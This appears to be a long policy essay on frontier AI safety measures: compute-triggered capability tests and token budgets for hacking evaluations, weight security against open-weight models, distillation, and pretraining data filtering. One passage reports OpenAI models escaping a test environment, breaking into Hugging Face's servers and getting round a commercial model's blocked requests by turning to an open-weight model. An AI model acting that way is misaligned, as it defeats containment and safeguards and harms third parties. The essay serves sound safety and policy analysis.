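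Developers may have little time to agree on a limit. If OpenAI's loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year from its November model's 0.732, it will reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the pace of 2022 to 2025, the same declines would have taken between one and a half and two and a half years.

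## Capability tests triggered by compute and run on a fixed budget

A test of the finished model can detect abilities that pretraining loss misses, because it measures them regardless of how the developer produced them. Since 2023, AI companies have relied on such tests to check, before releasing a model, whether it can do something dangerous, such as give expert help with a biological weapon. In the early tests, companies decided when to test again largely by how much training compute had grown, and they gave the model a limited number of tokens for each task. Both practices suited the old way of building models.

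### Anthropic's fourfold rule

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first such policy from a major AI company (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded half the time on tasks that test for early signs that it could copy itself and survive unaided. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model came close to level 3 before the security required for that level was ready.

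Anthropic would test for level 3 whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute is roughly the compute a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. If a developer doubles its actual compute and adopts methods twice as efficient, effective compute grows fourfold. The rule therefore accounted for algorithmic progress, which the legal thresholds do not. Anthropic would also test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

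Anthropic built a safety margin into the tests, aiming for them to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided a warning could increase its effective compute at most fourfold before the next test, which would bring it to about two-thirds of the dangerous level.

Anthropic gave loss on a test set as an example of how to track effective compute, but reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without lowering that loss. OpenAI's o1 was much more capable than GPT-4o but had the same pretraining loss. By that measure, effective compute had not grown, so only the three-month rule would have prompted a new test.

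Other companies chose different intervals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests at every twofold increase in effective compute, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase.

Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the fourfold figure but applied it to results on automated tests in risky subjects, and lengthened the calendar interval to six months. In AGORA, a database of AI rules, the entry *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* describes that version as using capability thresholds to trigger stronger safeguards. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, makes Risk Reports central and includes provisions on their timing, publication and external review. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, kept that structure.

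### What a failed test shows

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has the ability, but a failure shows only that it failed with the tokens, attempts and tools available. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a model can do. It committed to testing with nearly the best techniques it knew, including fine-tuning, tool use and better prompts. But training could still continue if a test gave no warning, so in practice the result served as an upper bound, with the sixfold margin to cover errors.

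Inference scaling can use up that margin. At the exchange rates between inference and training given earlier, about 8 to 13 times more inference has the same effect as six times more training compute. The comparison is rough because those rates come from other kinds of test, but users can easily increase inference by more than 13 times.

The number of attempts matters too. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts. If each attempt costs $10, the average cost of a success is $200. The security company Irregular recommends using this cost per success to judge whether an attack would be worth the money to an attacker. The figure is less informative when a failed attempt alerts the defender.

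Tools can also change the result without any new training. Ansari points out that a fairly modest model can become a powerful agent when a developer gives it memory, tools and a program that lets it work in repeated steps.

### Hacking scores and token budgets

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how much the token budget affects test results. Testers limit the tokens in each attempt to keep tests affordable and comparable. Extra tokens rarely helped older models, because they lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from mistakes.

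That had changed by March 2026, when AISI published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private hacking tests on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A tool condensed the earlier work so that a model could continue after filling its context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. Recent models performed better with budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. They solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

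Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI could not fully separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it, and its samples were too small to give precise success rates.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July, extended the work to other subjects. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tests by about 25 per cent. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI argues that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. If that is right, tests of biological advice may resemble HealthBench more than hacking tests, and running them on a small budget would be less misleading.

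The budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI reports a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models on its hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The horizon also grew about 60 per cent faster over the previous year when AISI used the larger budget, because newer models gain more from extra tokens.

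Results at the lower limit are still worth publishing. AISI explains that without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, models solve so many of its narrow tasks that it can't calculate a horizon. A fixed budget lets evaluators compare models released months apart, but it is much less suitable for deciding whether any of them is safe to release.

### A hardened network with no planted way in

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range with weak defences. AISI reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

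The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much better defended network with no deliberate weakness. It expected no model released in 2026 to complete it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

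The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. The medians for GPT-6 Astra were 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. These costs are based on OpenAI's public prices, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

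With a limit of 50 million tokens, at least half of the GPT-6.2 Astra runs would have failed, unless the model had adapted to the smaller budget. The choice of budget could therefore affect a company's safety decisions. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model Critical, a level that covers cyberattacks of this severity, if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a goal. OpenAI has rated both Astra models Critical.

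AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports. That is reasonable as a description of the models, since larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance might improve on these results. Several test conditions, however, made the task easier than a real attack:

- The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public versions.
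- The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responding to the attack.
- AISI had switched off one set of Windows protections, and the software lacked recent security updates.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details.

The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The centre still thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided.

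### Larger budgets and curves of score against budget

The simplest fix is to allow more tokens. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average hacking run cost about $10 in March and none cost more than $60. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each. Long runs also take days, which is awkward for a company that wants to release a model.

AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to identify the point at which more tokens stop bringing harder tasks within reach. It is also developing ways to predict expensive runs from cheap ones. If success rises with the logarithm of the budget, a tester can use this formula:

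S(T) = S₀ + b × log₂(T / T₀)

S(T) is the success rate with T tokens, S₀ is the rate measured with T₀ tokens, and b is the gain from each doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. The larger budget is about 4.6 doublings of the smaller one, so b is about 5.4 percentage points. One more doubling, to 100 million tokens, gives a predicted rate of about 35 per cent.

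This line can't rise past 100 per cent success and may level off much sooner. It is also a poor guide to success on a single long task. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures and predicted more. Counting partial progress helps. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, of which Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 on average.

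Testers can also estimate a sensible minimum token budget before they start. AISI compared 289 hacking and software tasks and found that an agent needs more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens, and a week-long task takes billions. The number of tokens needed varies widely between tasks, but a limit of a few million is too low to test whether an agent can do a week's work.

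The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, also includes inference compute among the possible trigger points for lighter tests during a model's development. In full evaluations, signatories must make a serious effort to draw out the model's abilities, for example by adjusting the compute available during the test. The Code does not set a number of tokens, so developers still have to decide how much compute is enough.

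### The budget to assume when costs are falling

A test before release should allow for how much inference someone could afford at any time while the model is available. If the price of inference falls by a factor of r each year, the same money buys r^t times as many tokens after t years. A test that used T tokens would therefore need T × r^t tokens to cover use t years after release.

Suppose a tester allows 50 million tokens per run, at an average cost of $10, and people will use the model for two years. If costs fall fivefold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate, then by the end of that period $10 will cover a limit 25 times higher, or 1.25 billion tokens. For AISI's example model, the formula predicts that success will rise from 30 to 55 per cent with no change to the weights. Testing at the higher limit at release would cost about $250 per run. For 78 tasks with ten attempts each,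 the total would rise from $7,800 to $195,000, which a leading developer could easily afford. Time is a bigger obstacle, because at the pace of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, 1.25 billion tokens would take about 11 days.

A fivefold yearly fall in cost is probably too fast for a single model. Epoch AI's estimate covers the cost of reaching a given level of ability, and much of that fall comes from newer models, which get their own tests. The median cost of completing Zero Energy dropped by 61 per cent between GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, but the second model was also better. For a fixed set of weights, cheaper chips alone would double the affordable budget in about two years, which would raise the predicted success rate only to 35 per cent. More efficient ways of running the model and better tools would raise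 it further.

The starting budget matters at least as much as the rate of decline. A criminal who expects a large ransom can already spend far more than $10 on one target, so a tester should base the starting budget on what an attacker could likely spend rather than on what a test usually costs.

A company that keeps a model on its own servers doesn't have to get this forecast right at release, because it can repeat the test as costs fall, limit how many tokens a customer uses, or withdraw the model. None of this is possible once people have downloaded the weights. The National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. The developer of such a model would have to choose a test budget that covers an indefinite period.

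## Protecting model weights when strong models can be downloaded

A developer controls a model only while its weights stay private. This is one reason that in 2023 Anthropic made security a condition of further training.

### RAND's case for guarding the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, sets out how to protect weights from theft, drawing on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Its main argument is that the weights are the product of everything that makes a frontier model hard to build: the data, the methods, and computation that reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights can skip all of that and needs only the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and chips to run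 it. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can block harmful requests, watch for misuse and ban customers, but it can't do any of this when a thief runs a stolen copy.

Weights are also easier to guard than other secrets, such as a model's architecture, which an engineer can remember and many employees need to know. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and most staff can work with them through software without having access to the file itself. Even so, RAND counted at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

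RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff, and defined five security levels according to which attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies |
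| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. The experts agreed on the lower levels but not the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

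The scheme assumes that the dangerous ability exists only in the guarded copies. RAND accepted that once a developer has published a model, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value. The same reasoning applies if another developer publishes an equally capable model. Good security would still protect the first company's business but would do much less for public safety.

### How far behind downloadable models are

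In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the date each major open-weight model became available with the earlier date when a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a general capability index.

The leading open model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

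These figures measure the lag back from the open model, so they can understate how long a closed model stays unmatched. By Raschka's dates, Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Of the open models he names, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first to pass it, 148 days later.

The estimated lag is longer for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) used Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests and found that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The older GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on short tasks, but on The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got only as far as a model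 almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

Part of the difference between three months and six or seven comes from which subject is measured. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January on Epoch AI's general index. Closed models also improved unusually sharply at hacking in April, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warned that its results did not show whether open models would do the same.

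Lee and Barry published on 16 October, 19 days before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, so the hacking lag may have shrunk since then.

Results also depend on whether developers can see the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. A developer can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. In *On Kimi K3*, a review of an earlier model, thezvi thought K3 probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use. He also noted that Moonshot reported all its scores at maximum effort, which typically used many more tokens than similar tests of closed models. His median guess was that K3 was six months behind.

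The hacking figures are more relevant to weight security than the general ones, because hacking ability could do serious harm. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, thought GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open model at its release, but found it significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

### What a few months of secrecy buy

Suppose a company releases a closed model on day 0 and another developer publishes an equally capable open model on day L. Someone who steals the closed weights on day s gets a model that capable L − s days before they could have downloaded one. After day L, the theft gains them nothing.

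Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it on 4 November. A thief who stole the Fable weights on 1 October would have had a model that strong 34 days earlier than by waiting for Kimi. If downloadable models took six and a half months to match Fable at hacking, the weights would be worth stealing for that purpose until about mid-March 2027.

A lead in time is also a lead in ability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports an estimate by Lyptus Research that the length of hacking task AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If the length doubles every D months, a model with a lead of L months can handle tasks longer by this factor:

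advantage = 2^(L / D)

With D at 5.7 months, a lead of three months gives a factor of 1.4, and a lead of six and a half months gives 2.2. METR estimates that progress in Anthropic's models is twice as fast as it was in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, the same leads would give factors of 2.1 and 4.9. A shorter lag therefore does not always mean a smaller difference in ability. Thezvi made the same point about Kimi K3, which was fewer months behind than its predecessors, although "the months are denser now".

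AISI regards the lag as time for companies and governments to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before criminals get similar abilities without safeguards. Open models did little to impede AISI's testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but it complied when they tried again. If open-weight models match the Astra models at hacking during 2027, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects, defenders will have had 4 to 15 months to prepare since OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

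Whether a six-month delay is long enough depends on the danger. A software company can fix a flaw within weeks, although users remain exposed until they install the update. Biological defences may take much longer. *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears a capable model could help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while building defences would take years at best. If he is right, a six-month delay would postpone a biological attack but do little to help people prepare for it.

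Some commentators have concluded too early that open models settle the debate over restricting closed ones. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read a June warning from the Five Eyes security agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep offensive AI from malicious users. But CAISI's assessment put GLM-5.2, the strongest open model for hacking at the time, well behind the closed models in that debate.

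### Unreleased models and whether the lead will last

All these lags start from a closed model's public release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Kaplan's figures support this for Anthropic, which in November had an internal model that scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2 on the company's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Edwards and Emberson equate eight points on Epoch AI's public index with about four months of progress. If the two versions use the same scale, the internal model was about three and a half months ahead of Fable 5.2. The best downloadable model would then be roughly half a year behind Anthropic's strongest model, even on general tests.

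Weight security therefore keeps most of its value for models a company has not released. A thief would gain the longest lead from them, and no customer can study their answers. Anthropic has postponed a large training run to January 2027, partly to strengthen its protection of weights. If the run produces a much stronger model, its weights will be the most worth stealing, so it makes sense to improve security before they exist.

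Defenders of weight security also argue that open models may fall further behind. The Interconnects blog post *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead through reinforcement learning on feedback from their users, which developers who only publish their models don't collect. It treats the long-term gap as more a question of economics than of ability, because developers need revenue to pay for the next model.

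Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, found the opposite trend. In September it estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones and that the length of task they could do was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and either rate could change before then. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, which does not suggest that open models are about to catch up.

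### What stolen weights cost to run

Ord gives a different reason why weights may matter less. When developers improve performance through more inference, whoever steals the model still has to pay for that inference. He imagines that training stays at about the level of GPT-5 while inference grows 100-fold. Most of the cost would then come from running the model, so a thief who wanted to offer it at scale would save relatively little.

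For example, suppose a model costs $200 million to train and someone wants it to do 100 million tasks. If each task costs $1 to run, the total cost is $300 million, and stealing the weights saves two-thirds of it. If each task costs $100, the total is $10.2 billion, and stealing the weights saves about 2 per cent.

Ord makes an exception for attackers who need only a few valuable answers, such as information for building a biological or chemical weapon. A hundred tasks at $100 each would cost them $10,000, so expensive inference would hardly deter them. Inference scaling might even help them, because it lets more models reach the performance they need. Such an attacker may be able to use an older open model and so have no reason to steal one. Inference scaling thus weakens the case for weight security both by making stolen models expensive to run and by giving some attackers an alternative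 to theft, but only the added expense makes the public safer.

So far, running costs do not look high enough to prevent misuse on a moderate scale. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models they most resembled. At RAND's 2024 ceiling of half a cent per thousand tokens, the same attempt would have cost $500. A million attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost $46 million, less than OpenAI reportedly spent on training GPT-4.

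*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a case close to Ord's exception. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. A state or criminal group could easily afford that, and would not need to steal any weights because GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model.

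Hardware is a more practical obstacle. Tom's Hardware reports that the weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists at least 64 AI chips, although other software can run it on eight of Nvidia's largest. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leading model on the index Mozilla used. An individual at home therefore can't make full use of the strongest open weights, but an organisation that can rent a few servers can.

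### Distillation through paid access

A rival can also distil a model without seeing its weights, by buying access and collecting its answers to many prompts. RAND's list of attacks already included distillation, and its SL3 includes limits on how many requests one set of credentials can make. But a determined buyer can spread requests over many accounts, and a company that sells answers can't stop customers from keeping them.

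Anthropic and OpenAI have accused several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this in breach of their terms of service, according to Shepard and Eastland in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly used American models to build Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. China rejected the accusations. 吕 (2026) reports in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* that Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, said K3's improvement came mainly from original work on its architecture.

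Thezvi thinks distillation from Claude, probably mostly from Fable, clearly accounts for some of K3's gains but nowhere near all of them. He credits many of them to K3's size, since its 2.8 trillion parameters made it the largest open model so far. K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. This is only weak evidence that distillation wasn't decisive, because earlier models on the trend may have relied on it too.

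The dates also limit what Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5. People were discussing K3 by 17 July, less than six weeks after Fable 5 came out. Moonshot probably could not have pretrained such a large model on Fable's answers in that time, though it could have used them in post-training. Thezvi likewise judged K3 closer to the frontier in post-training than in pretraining.

Distillation matters for weight security even if it explains only part of why downloadable models are catching up. Stronger security doesn't stop it, because the company itself supplies the outputs used for training. Withholding the model would stop it, but the company would lose the revenue that funds the next one.

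A later report from RAND extends the five levels to algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. These are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a rival who learns them has less need for anyone else's weights.

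### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 made these questions political. According to reports in July, American officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five technology companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, replied on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It compares open weights to open-source software, which began in the 1980s as a challenge to companies' control of their code and now supports most of the internet. Anthropic did not sign, but the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, including OpenAI, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*.

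The signatories argued that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced AI without training it themselves, and prevent a few companies from capturing all the gains. Ergocun (2026), in *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*, reports that they acknowledged distinct risks but opposed a ban. They argued that closed models can also be breached and misused, that relying on them alone creates single points of failure, and that publishing weights allows many researchers to find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They also defended distillation as a legitimate technique. In the text posted by Microsoft, they called for targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction from closed models instead of sweeping restrictions on distillation.

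They had a recent example in their favour. OpenAI had just disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. While Hugging Face was responding to the attack, a commercial model's safeguards blocked its requests, so it got help from GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, instead.

Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, answered on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression, which it could do whether or not anyone published the weights. He also feared that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks and biological attacks, and thought open weights made this risk somewhat worse because nobody can monitor or recall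 them. But a ban on business use would do little to stop such attackers, who are rarely legitimate American businesses. He disagreed with the letter's claims that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

David Sacks accused Anthropic of lobbying to hamper Chinese competitors that threatened its business. Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, had taken a harder line on Chinese models before OpenAI signed the letter. LeMagIT's *Défense de l'IA open weight* reports that he thought the government didn't need an explicit ban, because agencies could create enough legal uncertainty to make regulated companies back away.

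Amodei proposed tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests matter most for weight security because they could stop a developer from publishing a model as dangerous as those other companies spend heavily to protect. RAND had similarly advised developers to consider a model's risks before deciding whether to publish it. The Free Press Journal's *'Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models'* reports that Amodei accepted that testing would need support from other countries, including China, to be truly effective. An American testing law alone could not stop Moonshot, the Chinese company that publishes the strongest open model, from releasing its next one.

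## Filtering training data when models write the data

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can undo, with little compute, the training that taught it to refuse harmful requests. Pretraining filtering is meant to build a safeguard into the weights themselves. The developer removes text about a dangerous subject before training so that the model never learns about it.

The method assumes that dangerous knowledge reaches a model through documents that people wrote and the developer collected. AI models now write or rewrite much of the training text, so knowledge that a filter removed from web pages could return in text that a model wrote.

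### How filtering works

The developer first defines the subject to remove, which is hard because the same biology is often used for both medicine and weapons. A classifier then scores how likely each document is to concern that subject, and the developer removes every document above a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more dangerous text but also removes more harmless science. The developer then adds other documents or repeats the remaining ones to keep the amount of training the same. Researchers test the finished model and one trained on unfiltered text, comparing their knowledge of the removed subject and their general ability.

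In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data for models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They aimed to remove biology text that served as a proxy for knowledge useful to someone making a biological weapon. They first used a language model to draw up a blocklist of terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92 per cent of pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, judged the rest. It used less than 1 per cent as much compute as training the model.

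The strictest version removed every document the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42 per cent of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96 per cent of documents there.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. A model can score 46 per cent on it by always choosing the longest answer, while guessing among the four options would score 25. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general tests did not noticeably fall.

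In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. They compared six kinds of classifier. They had no labelled documents to test them on, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write harmful and harmless examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also classified these examples best, with an F1 score of 0.96 (the maximum is 1, and both missed documents and false alarms lower the score). A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to scan the whole training set.

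The filter built on the small model lowered accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Since guessing scores 25, Chen and colleagues measure the loss against the part above chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

The filter cut the model's margin over guessing on the filtered subject by a third, with no significant drop on tests of prose, code, mathematics, science or general knowledge. The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so this is a weaker test of filtering than *Deep Ignorance*.

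Both teams removed whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, because a harmless document can contain a few dangerous lines. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from stray French sentences in English pages. Using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material, they trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered model's loss on medical text with about 7,000 times less compute, compared with about 30 times less when they filtered whole documents. Both factors grew with model size, which is encouraging because researchers have so far openly tested the method only on small models.

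### How long the missing knowledge stays missing

Someone who downloads a filtered model can train it on the missing subject. The models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining withstood. Training on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject.

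The protection is much less impressive when measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing, if suitable text were available. In their own experiment, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size, up to 3 billion parameters. But about $80 of chip time restored the lost performance even in the largest model.

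The main obstacle is therefore getting the text. O'Brien and colleagues say the WMDP datasets and tests, a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous material, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make. They expect the dangerous material to be harder to assemble, but say nobody understands well how much effort it would take.

A filtered model can also use dangerous text that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked models each question with and without the abstract. Filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training combined with supplied text.

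O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model. That answer is good for a single fact, but less good for a task that requires combining many papers. Developers now also train models to look things up. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from Reflection, lists web search among the tasks used for reinforcement learning. In a closed model, the ability to use supplied text can be an advantage, because the company could give vetted researchers a database that other customers can't reach.

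### How much training text models now write

Developers rarely publish the exact share of synthetic data. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the clearest figures. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for the Trinity models, of which about 6.5 trillion were rewritten web pages, 1 trillion multilingual text and 0.8 trillion code. Trinity Large, which has open weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a mix of 20 trillion. The report does not give the synthetic share of that mix, but if all 8 trillion tokens went into it, the share was about 40 per cent.

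Other reports are vaguer about how much synthetic data they used. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models trained on more than 30 trillion tokens each, and mentions synthetic rephrasing "at scale" without giving an amount. *Motif 3* (2026) lists synthetic question-and-answer pairs among its 12.5 trillion tokens. *It's All Training* (2026), by contrast, describes small models trained entirely on synthetic text based on encyclopedic sources.

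The type of synthetic data matters as much as the amount. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a corpus with natural, semi-synthetic and fully synthetic parts. Semi-synthetic data includes altered web pages and new or corrected solutions to existing problems, so its subject matter comes from a source the developer could have filtered. In fully synthetic data, a model generates both the task and the solution, and any facts not in its prompt come from that model's own training.

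### How removed knowledge could return

A student model learns from the outputs of another model, the teacher. If the teacher trained on unfiltered text, its outputs may contain facts that the developer removed from the web pages used to train the student. The developer can run the same filter over the teacher's outputs, but the filter may not have been built to catch knowledge in forms such as worked exercises or imaginary conversations.

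Rewriting also multiplies mistakes. Suppose that a filter misses 2 per cent of dangerous documents, and that the developer makes ten rewritten versions of every document that passes. Each missed document then appears eleven times in the training set. Filtering again after the rewriting helps, but it has to succeed on every version. If its errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the eleven versions got through the second check would be:

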